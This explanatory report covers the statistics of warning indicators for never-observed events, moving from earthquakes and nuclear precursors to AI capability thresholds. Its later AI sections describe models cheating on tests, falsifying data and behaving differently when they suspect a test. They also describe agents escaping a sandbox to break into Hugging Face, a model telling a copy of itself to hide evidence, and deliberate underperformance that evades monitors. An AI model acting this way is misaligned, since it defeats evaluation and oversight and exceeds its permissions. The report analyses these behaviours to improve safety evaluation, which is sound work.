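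## What can be scored when the target event has never occurred?

The testers in California scored forecasts against 31 earthquakes in the RELM experiment and 597 in the next-day experiment. When the target event has never happened, there are no events to score a warning against, and most of the scores described so far fail or mislead.

### Zero divided by zero

Molchan and Keilis-Borok treat the miss rate ν as a long-run rate over many events. When there are no events, ν is zero divided by zero, so a warning method can't be plotted on the error diagram and its efficiency is undefined. The binomial formula gives every method a p-value of 1, because any method is certain to catch at least zero events.

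A tester can still measure the alarm fraction τ, but τ alone favours indicators that never sound. Suppose one warning indicator has sounded for six months of the past ten years (τ = 0.05) and another has never sounded. The second has no misses, no false alarms and τ = 0, as would an indicator that was never switched on. Molchan's loss formula also gives the second a better score than the first, because the observed loss from misses is zero for both, no matter how heavily it weights a miss.

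Probability forecasts have the same problem. When no events have occurred, the Poisson log-likelihood is minus the expected number of events, so a forecast that the event is impossible gets the best score. That forecast's score drops to minus infinity when the first event occurs.

When alarms cover several places, even the alarm fraction needs a weight for each place based on the target events expected there. With no events on record, those weights have to come from theory or guesswork.

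### The first few events

The first events provide only limited evidence about whether an indicator works. If its alarms are active 10% of the time, each event has a 10% chance of occurring during an alarm by luck alone.

| Target events | Caught | Probability of doing at least as well by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.052 |

The third row is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. An indicator with this alarm fraction cannot reach the 5% level on a single event. Two hits in three events do reach it, but one more miss would raise the probability above 5%.

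A single miss is also weak evidence against an indicator. An indicator that catches half of all events, which would be an excellent record at τ = 0.1, has a 50% chance of missing the first event.

These probabilities apply to one indicator chosen in advance. If researchers are watching 20 independent indicators, each on for 10% of the time, there is an 88% chance that at least one is on when the first event occurs. That indicator's developers could then truthfully say that it had caught every event so far.

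### What ten quiet years show

A period without events does put a limit on how frequent they can be. For a Poisson process with a constant rate r, the probability of no events in T years is e^(−rT). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the rate:

r = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3/T

After ten years without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 0.3 per year, because any higher rate would have produced at least one event with a probability above 95%. A rate of 0.3 still means a 26% chance of an event in the coming year, so ten quiet years rule out very little. Lowering the bound to 0.01 per year would take 300 quiet years.

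Assuming a constant rate is reasonable for the slow movement of tectonic plates but much less so for a technology that changes every year. If the rate has doubled each year, the early years add almost no evidence about the latest rate, and the whole decade is equivalent to only about two years at that rate. The bound on the latest rate is then 1.5 per year, five times the bound for a constant rate.

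The calculation also assumes that someone would have recorded the event if it had happened. People can only look back on a history without human extinction, however high the risk was, so the bound may be too low for extinction.

### Running one method in many places

Seismologists can collect events faster by applying the same method to many regions at once, as the developers of M8 and RTP did. In M8's forward test, 18 target earthquakes occurred in 18 years across an area equal to about 65 of its circles, an average of about one per circle every 65 years. At that rate, a test in one circle would need about 650 years to collect ten.

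Pooling assumes that an alarm means the same thing in every region, and M8's record has too few earthquakes per region to check this. Luen and Stark are sceptical about borrowing information between regions. They argue that large earthquakes are too rare to show which statistical model is right. The rules that link the rates of small and large earthquakes generally come from data elsewhere, and Luen and Stark question whether those rules apply to an area as small as the San Francisco Bay area.

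Pooled cases also need to be reasonably independent. Twenty companies that train similar AI systems by similar methods may provide far fewer than 20 separate trials.

Pooling also helps little when the target is a single worldwide catastrophe. If a hundred AI systems each run for ten years without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 0.003 events per system per year. Across all hundred systems, that still allows 0.3 events per year worldwide, the same bound as without pooling.

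### Scoring small events instead of large ones

A tester can also score a substitute for the target event, one that is more frequent or less severe. This assumes that small and large events have the same causes and that their frequencies are related in a known way.

Molchan and Romashkova relied on the second assumption when they estimated M8's alarm fraction from smaller earthquakes:

rate of magnitude 8 or more = rate of magnitude 5.5 or more × 10^(−2.5b)

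With a Gutenberg–Richter slope b of 1, about one in 316 of these earthquakes reaches magnitude 8. Because the range of magnitudes is so wide, an error of 0.1 in b makes the estimated rate wrong by a factor of 1.8. Using regional slopes instead of a single worldwide one reduced the weight of the steepest regions by a factor of 3 to 5.5 relative to the others. For 1985 to 2009, this lowered M8's alarm fraction from 41% to 35% and its p-value from about 7% to 2.2%.

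Molchan and Romashkova checked the law in 19 subregions and found that it held from magnitude 5.5 to 8 in nearly all of them, but the check is weakest for the largest earthquakes. When a region has had fewer than about ten of these, the plotted line tends to bend downwards even if the law is true, because the average logarithm of a small, variable count is lower than the logarithm of its average.

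Some seismologists argue that the Gutenberg-Richter law fails on individual faults. Under the characteristic-earthquake hypothesis, a fault segment tends to break repeatedly in large earthquakes of similar size, which occur more often than the law predicts from the segment's small earthquakes. Suppose a fault has an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more every ten years. With b = 1, it should have one of magnitude 7 or more every 1,000 years, but geologists who dig trenches across it might find traces of one every 200 years. Extrapolation would then underestimate the rate of these large earthquakes by a factor of five.

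Critics of the hypothesis, including Kagan, reply that this excess can be an artefact. Researchers often draw the study area around a fault because it has had a large earthquake. They may also be comparing a few decades of small earthquakes with thousands of years of large ones, and those decades may have been unusually quiet. Part of this dispute does not apply to M8's circles, because each is much larger than the fault rupture in a magnitude 8 earthquake.

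Even if the rate of small events perfectly predicted the rate of large ones, that would not show that the same signs precede both. A developer who scores a warning indicator on small events as substitutes for large ones has to defend that assumption separately.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators study faults that could have led to an accident but did not. In 1978 a review group advised the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse such faults systematically. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. In this programme, a precursor is a real fault or disturbance that could have formed part of an accident, rather than a sign that an accident is coming.

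The programme calculates one of two probabilities, as the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains. If something disrupted the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability:

CCDP = P(core damage | the disturbance and faults that occurred)

In effect, they take the failures that happened as given and ask how likely it was that the remaining safeguards would fail too. If equipment was broken but nothing disrupted the plant, they calculate the increase in risk while it was broken:

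ΔCDP = P(core damage in that period | the fault) − P(core damage in that period | no fault)

Suppose a backup generator is out of order for a tenth of a year at a plant that loses outside power an average of 0.05 times a year. Without the generator, 2% of these losses would lead to core damage, compared with 0.01% normally. The outage therefore raises the probability of core damage by 0.1 × 0.05 × (0.02 − 0.0001), or about 1 in 10,000.

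An event generally counts as a precursor if the probability that it leads to core damage is at least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million), as "important" at 10⁻⁴ and as "significant" at 10⁻³. Some plants have a higher threshold for disturbances, equal to the risk from a standard loss of cooling. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 had a core damage probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶ but did not count, because Waterford's threshold was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. A loss of outside power at South Texas in July did count, although its probability was lower, at 4 × 10⁻⁶. The number of precursors is therefore an imperfect measure of danger.

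A fire at Browns Ferry, Alabama, in March 1975 has the highest score in the NRC's list of significant precursors. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to electrical cables, and Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems. Operators shut the reactor down and cooled it by opening relief valves remotely and using pumps designed for other purposes. Given what the fire had disabled, the NRC puts the probability of core damage at 0.4. A simple tally of accidents would have counted the fire as zero because the core was not damaged.

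This method improves on such a tally because many of its inputs come from experience. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) reports that analysts in the first study used plant records from 1969 to 1979 to estimate how often disturbances occurred. They estimated each system's probability of failure by comparing the number of times it failed with the number of times it had to work. They then combined these figures in an event tree, a diagram that shows each possible sequence of successes and failures.

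The event tree is also the method's main weakness, because the calculated risk leaves out any accident path that nobody has included in the tree. Most of the NRC's current plant models omit fires and floods that start inside the plant, even though the worst precursor on its list was an internal fire. Analysts must assess those dangers separately, often without calculating an exact figure.

### Do the nuclear totals match experience?

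If the core-damage probabilities assigned to precursors are right, their sum should be close to the number of core-damage accidents. The NRC lists 49 significant precursors between June 1973 and February 2002, and their probabilities add up to about 1.02. One accident, Three Mile Island, damaged a core at an American commercial plant during those years.

This close agreement is weak evidence. A single accident is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any expected number between about 0.03 and 5.6. Browns Ferry and a 1978 event at Rancho Seco, California, account for 0.7 of the total. The list also leaves out Three Mile Island because it ended in core damage, so the total excludes the probability analysts would have given that sequence before they knew its outcome.

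The years after the accident allow an even weaker check. The estimated probabilities of core damage for the 16 significant precursors from 1980 onwards add up to only 0.061, and none of these precursors led to core damage. But zero accidents would also be compatible with an expected total of almost 3, about 49 times higher.

Analysts also scored the precursors of the 1970s in hindsight, since the first study came out in 1982. In one of them, in September 1977, a pressure relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The programme gave the Davis-Besse event a probability of 0.001, among the lowest on the list. Engineers could have learned more from how the event unfolded than from that number.

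The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, concluded in 1982 that the first study's overall estimate of the frequency of severe core damage was 30 times too high. The institute's own estimate was lower partly because it included operating time up to 1982 without adding the precursors from 1979 to 1982, and partly because it gave credit for safety improvements made after Three Mile Island. There was only one accident to compare the estimates with, so even a thirtyfold disagreement was hard to settle from experience.

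Adding the probabilities can also count the same danger twice. Suppose a plant loses outside power 0.1 times a year, its generator is out of order 2% of the time, and core damage follows if both happen together. The true rate of core damage is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per year. Losses of power contribute 0.002 a year to the precursor total, because the generator might have failed. Generator failures contribute another 0.002, because the power might have gone out, so the total is twice the true rate. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compared the simple sum with three other ways of estimating the accident rate from the same records.

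The NRC uses the sum mainly to follow changes over time. Its yearly index divides the total probability by the number of years of reactor operation, and a fault that lasted several years can count in each of those years. A few events dominate this index. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) attributes about 24% of the total risk from 292 precursors over 20 years to one event, the discovery of a badly corroded reactor vessel head and other faults at Davis-Besse in 2002. Between 2015 and 2024, two of 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

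A similar programme for AI would need an event tree from an observed failure, such as a system evading its monitors, to a catastrophe. Reactor engineers know which safeguards stand between a stuck valve and a melted core, and they have decades of records on how often each one fails. Without comparable knowledge for AI, the estimated probability of a catastrophe given the observed failure would mostly reflect the analyst's opinion.

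### Predicting what other forecasters will say

If people have to rely on opinion, they can at least try to elicit careful forecasts. Forecasters normally have a reason to be careful because they are scored on what happens, but a forecast about human extinction by 2100 cannot be scored in time to reward anyone.

In 2021, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that can't be checked against an outcome. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question separately, and each forecaster scores better the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to be well informed and to reason carefully, their best strategy is to look for the correct answer, because they expect the other group to reach it too. The researchers reported that, in an experiment with questions that could be checked, the method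 worked about as well as scoring people on the real outcomes.

The main objection is that forecasters are rewarded for agreement. If a forecaster has good evidence that a risk is 10% but expects the other group to say 2%, she scores best by answering 2%. Both groups can also make the same mistake, or settle on a well-known published figure, and still score very well. Success on ordinary questions does not remove this concern, because forecasters have had years of feedback on similar events but none on human extinction.

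Reciprocal scoring measures how well someone understands what other informed people believe. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used it in a 2022 tournament on existential risks with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments). The median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Someone who predicted both medians exactly would have earned a perfect reciprocal score, even though the two figures differ by a factor of eight and both may be wrong.

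### Questions that should change a forecast

Forecasters can also identify earlier events that should change their minds. Let U be the ultimate event and c an indicator event that will be settled sooner. A consistent forecaster's probabilities must satisfy

P(U) = P(c) × P(U | c) + P(not c) × P(U | not c)

The invented figures below are for a forecaster who puts the ultimate risk at 1%. The last column shows how far, on average, she expects the answer to move that estimate.

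| Indicator | P(c) | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Expected change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common but weak | 50% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| Dramatic but very rare | 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 0.1 |
| Fairly rare and relevant | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.9 |

The dramatic indicator would change her mind the most if it happened, but it almost certainly will not, so she expects to learn little from waiting for it. The third question is the most useful of the three. Researchers call this usefulness the question's value of information and often measure it with a logarithmic score instead of the simple change used here.

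In *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 study for FRI, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to find such questions about AI. They asked experts to build simplified networks of questions, in which the answer to one changes the probability of others. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a page where the public can forecast some of the same questions.

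Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the ultimate risk given each possible answer. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). A market page on Mantic lists some of the study's questions, including whether AI would cause an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030 and whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years until 2030.

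The factor of nine measures how much eight people expected to learn. The comparison suggests that interviewing experts produces more useful questions than choosing popular ones. But a forecaster with a mistaken theory of AI risk can consider a question highly informative even if its answer has no bearing on the real danger. A different group might also rank the questions differently.

Another FRI study found such a difference. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes discussions between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about whether researchers could align AI systems with human intentions. The sceptics put more weight on the development of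 lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, though often debated, seemed unlikely to change many minds.

The researchers expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups by 2030, so most of the disagreement was about matters that their short-term indicators would not settle.

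Once an indicator question has an answer, researchers can check whether forecasters gave the outcome a sensible probability and whether they then changed their estimate of the ultimate risk as they had said they would. A forecaster who moves from 1% to 5.5% as promised has been consistent, whether the true risk is 0.01% or 30%.

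## Which AI warning indicators are in use, and how have they been tested?

Several AI companies take precautions without waiting for forecasters to agree. They test each new model for dangerous capabilities and promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a set level. Crossing that level switches on an alarm, as in the farmer's 20 cm rule. But the alarm usually has no end date, and the companies rarely state how likely a disaster is while it is on.

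### OpenAI's capability levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The last column gives the ratings from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for the model OpenAI released that September.

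| Capability | What a Critical model could do | Harm the level should warn of | Astra's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or make a known one without human help | Millions of deaths | High |
| Cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal | Attacks on military or industrial systems, or on OpenAI itself | Critical |
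| AI self-improvement | Fully automate AI research | New risks that appear faster than people can identify and control them | Below High |

OpenAI defined its Critical level for cybersecurity more than 16 months before Astra became the first model to receive that rating, so it did not write the definition to fit that model. But the definition refers to "many" systems without giving a number. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Experts also had Astra look for flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found exploitable ones in both. This is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous without safeguards, but OpenAI does not say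 what result would have kept it at High. The framework leaves that decision to judgment based on all the evidence.

OpenAI publishes numerical thresholds for biology, most of them set at about the 80th percentile of expert scores. Astra refuses many of the questions for safety reasons, which lowers its score, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct.

| Test for the High level | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
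|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from hands-on work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes three of the four thresholds under this rule and two without it. OpenAI had used the rule for earlier models, and it is the cautious choice because it can only raise a score.

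The tests for the Critical level in biology are newer. OpenAI retired two of its three earlier tests, added three, and found Astra below the threshold on all four. The closest result was 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60, on the test it had kept. OpenAI based the new tests' thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change them as it learns more. Because it published the new tests, their thresholds and Astra's results together, outsiders cannot confirm that it set the thresholds before seeing the results.

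OpenAI's own staff do most of the measuring. An internal advisory group recommends a decision, the company's leaders make it, and a committee of the board oversees them. Outside testers contribute, but they are less independent than the earthquake catalogues in a CSEP test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

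These levels predict harm only if test scores reflect what people could do with the model, and if that ability makes severe harm more likely. Researchers can study the first condition by checking whether the model helps people carry out real laboratory work, and OpenAI says further studies of this kind could change Astra's rating in biology. There are no outcomes against which to test the second condition. Testing it will stay difficult even after many alarms, because a company that declares a model dangerous also adds safeguards. If no disaster follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have posed that danger. Seismologists do not have this problem because an alarm cannot stop an earthquake.

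### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic uses similar levels for chemical and biological weapons. In July 2026 it treated its model Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, the level for producing known weapons, but not the next level. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Opus 5 did not cross it, because the model was "not close to substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers, and AI had not sped up the company's progress dramatically enough.

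An acceleration test is hard to apply because the company has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI. It may also come too late to serve as a warning. OpenAI's framework has a similar test, which a model meets if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and by the time a model meets it, the acceleration has been under way for months. OpenAI's leading indicator, an AI agent better at research than any human scientist, could come earlier but is harder to define.

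METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It draws on METR's own impressions of the model and a confidential supplement, which included results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. The review is a useful outside check on whether the evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion, but Anthropic supplied much of that evidence.

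Google DeepMind has an indicator that is closer to an earthquake alarm. Its safety framework sets critical capability levels, and its testers also use lower alert thresholds that a model should cross before it reaches a critical level. In 2025 its model Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The company judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but that a revised version might within the next few months.

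That statement has a target event and a rough time limit, so a tester could score a series of such alerts on an error diagram. The test would show whether alerts predict further progress in capability, which is easier to predict than a catastrophe. The test would also need an outside judge, because the same company decides when to issue an alert and when a model has reached the critical level.

### Rules that changed after the results

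OpenAI has revised its rules as its models have improved. It had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. The 2025 framework allows the release of models rated High if they have sufficient safeguards, and it drops the low and medium levels, which OpenAI says had played no part in its decisions. It also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and its safeguards would have to remain stronger than the competitor's.

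In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. Safety experts said that OpenAI had failed to add the protection its framework required in case a model acted on its own against its developers' wishes. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability.

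The wording allows both readings because the framework mentions long-range autonomy where it describes the possible harm, but not where it lists the safeguards that a High model needs. Nobody noticed this gap until the answer mattered, as with the disputed earthquake alarms that evaluators scored under both a loose and a strict reading.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that level for Astra. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release. It cited the preliminary results for Astra and a July incident in which its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical under the existing framework.

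Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dates back to 2023, and a company should replace a safety rule it knows is inadequate. But having good reasons for a revision doesn't make the earlier record easier to score. When CSEP improves a forecast, it keeps the old version running so that testers can compare the two. A developer could likewise keep reporting each new model's level under the old rules.

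A more recent proposal would change the indicator itself. In November 2026 OpenAI called for limits across the industry based partly on perplexity, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece that came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between eight equally likely options. CSEP uses the same logarithmic score for earthquake forecasts, so it is a well-understood measure of prediction.

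Perplexity's value as a warning sign is much less clear. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same.

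### Three values for one model

METR's time horizon shows how much an indicator can depend on its scoring rule. METR gives a model software tasks that take people between a few minutes and about a day, then estimates how long a task can be before the model's success rate falls to 50%. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

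| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Under the rule METR set before the test, the result is 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is about the same as the result for an older competitor, Claude Opus 4.6. But METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Setting a rule in advance prevents testers from choosing the result they like, but it does not fix a measurement that no longer works.

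Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out these attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and produces a figure far beyond the length of any task in the test. Cheating may itself be a warning sign, but a figure in hours would not reveal it under any of the three methods.

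METR still concluded that Sol was not close to automating AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In an earlier evaluation, METR had judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose this kind of risk. It then measured the time horizon of one such successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. The trend is a sensible reference model, but an evaluator who assumes it will continue will struggle to warn of a sudden jump, especially when the only direct measurement has failed.

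### When a model recognises the test

An AI model, unlike an earthquake, might behave differently when it is being watched. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can search this reasoning for signs that the model is treating the situation as a possible test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such signs in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the share was 50.6%.

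A simple calculation shows how this could distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate r when it does not suspect a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it suspects a test in a share a of the runs, the measured rate is

(1 − a) × r

If the model recognised 50.6% of the tests (a = 50.6%), testers would see about half of the true rate. They could correct for that if the model always wrote down its suspicions, but it may not. If it silently recognised 99% of the tests, they would see only a hundredth of the true rate.

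In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was fake, the result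 is weaker evidence that it would attack real systems. However, AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

In June METR had found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating and concealment partly reassuring, since OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra did misbehave much less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was also harder to monitor, as its written reasoning was less likely to reveal misconduct.

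OpenAI regards the improvement as real, and its tests offer some support. It built several of them after Astra's training had ended, so the model cannot have learned their answers. But if either a rise or a fall in the measured rate of misbehaviour can be good news, that rate is not yet a usable warning indicator. Researchers would need a separate measure of how much misbehaviour their tests miss.

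### Tests with an answer to compare

In 2025 Erik Jones and others at Anthropic published a method for forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in an ordinary test. Suppose a model answers 10,000 test questions without a harmful reply. Under the rule used for quiet years, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 harmful replies to ten million questions. The method gets more information from each question by estimating the probability that it produces a harmful reply, even if none has appeared. Jones and others found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of questions grows, so they could extrapolate from a small sample to a much larger one.

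They then compared their forecasts with larger samples. The method predicted several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, across up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had used to make the forecast. This test is closer to those in seismology than most tests of AI indicators, because the forecast event actually occurred. The method still assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, but real users may change what they ask, and some will search deliberately for weaknesses.

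OpenAI addressed part of this problem with Astra by testing it on real tasks. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each carry out the next step in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor then graded the results and flagged 34 of Astra's steps and 73 of Sol's as serious misbehaviour. If the flags are independent, two equally well-behaved models would differ this much by chance in about one in 6,000 comparisons.

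The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra's reasoning suggested suspicion of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

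The monitor flagged no actions by either model in the most serious category, in which a harmful act is part of a wider plan. Zero flags in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 18,000, so the simulation does not rule out such behaviour in wide use. OpenAI can check the simulation's prediction that the monitor will flag about half as many serious actions in real use of Astra as it did for Sol.

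In another kind of test, researchers hide a problem and ask others to find it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, while the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. The researchers knew the objective, so they could score hits and misses. But every team examined the same model, so the exercise could not measure how often such an audit would wrongly report a secret objective in a model that has none.

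OpenAI has since used a similar design to test automated monitors. It told Astra to carry out sabotage or to underperform on purpose, and hid those instructions from the monitors. Monitors with access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning detected most of the sabotage. Deliberate underperformance was far harder to detect, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably not do so reliably. This weakens every capability threshold, because a model that hides its abilities could stay below it. The test shows that Astra can underperform on purpose when told to, but there is no evidence that it did so in its own safety tests.

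Some human forecasts of AI progress have also been tested against real outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached that level in July 2025. One result shows little about a group's overall judgment, though it suggests that both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members make new forecasts every month, so a much larger record can build up.

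### Did anything warn of the 2026 incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents left their closed test environment without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which detected and contained the intrusion. OpenAI later disclosed that the agents ran on its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It had been testing their skill at cyberattacks and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work.

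OpenAI's High rating in cybersecurity is the best candidate for an advance warning. The company first gave a model this rating in February and had also rated Sol High. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had described the risk well, warning that a High model able to act independently for long periods might bypass its sandboxes and monitoring systems. The models in the July incident reportedly worked on their own for days.

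The rating is much less impressive as an alarm. By July, the framework had been in force for about 15 months and the alarm had been on for the last five, so a random alarm of the same length would have had a one in three chance of catching the break-in. Luck could therefore easily explain the success, if the break-in counts as one. On a strict reading, the target event has not occurred, because the rating should warn of severe harm as the framework defines it, and the break-in came nowhere near that.

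METR's evaluation, published on 26 June, contained a more specific warning sign. METR reported that Sol cheated unusually often, and that OpenAI had disclosed internal incidents in which the model tried to get around restrictions or told another copy of itself to hide evidence. In hindsight, this resembles what happened weeks later. But METR had set no threshold for cheating and did not predict a break-in. To find out whether cheating is a precursor to such incidents, researchers would need the cheating rates of many models, including those that never caused one.

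OpenAI later built a test to measure the behaviour directly, giving models extremely hard hacking tasks with a tempting but forbidden target nearby. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI reported 56% for Sol in an earlier announcement, and its launch page gave 48% for what appears to be the same test. The test is retrospective for Sol, because OpenAI designed it around an incident in which Sol had taken part. It works as a prediction for Astra, but only a narrow one, since Astra did attack forbidden targets in AISI's exercises.

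The incidents also changed how developers assessed their models. In September Anthropic explained one of its assessments by citing "increased uncertainty" after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Two months earlier, it had rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 acting against its developers' intentions, known as alignment risk, as very low. A useful warning indicator would have changed before the incidents.

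Monitoring while a model runs is more promising, because it can raise an alarm after a small breach but before a larger one. OpenAI was not monitoring every run that used tools during the July tests, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the model that escaped was not monitored. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

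The replay tested the system retrospectively on a single case, the same one that had led OpenAI to expand the system. The number of false alarms matters just as much. OpenAI's monitors have a top severity level for misconduct that is part of a wider harmful plan, and every alarm at that level outside artificial tests has so far been false.

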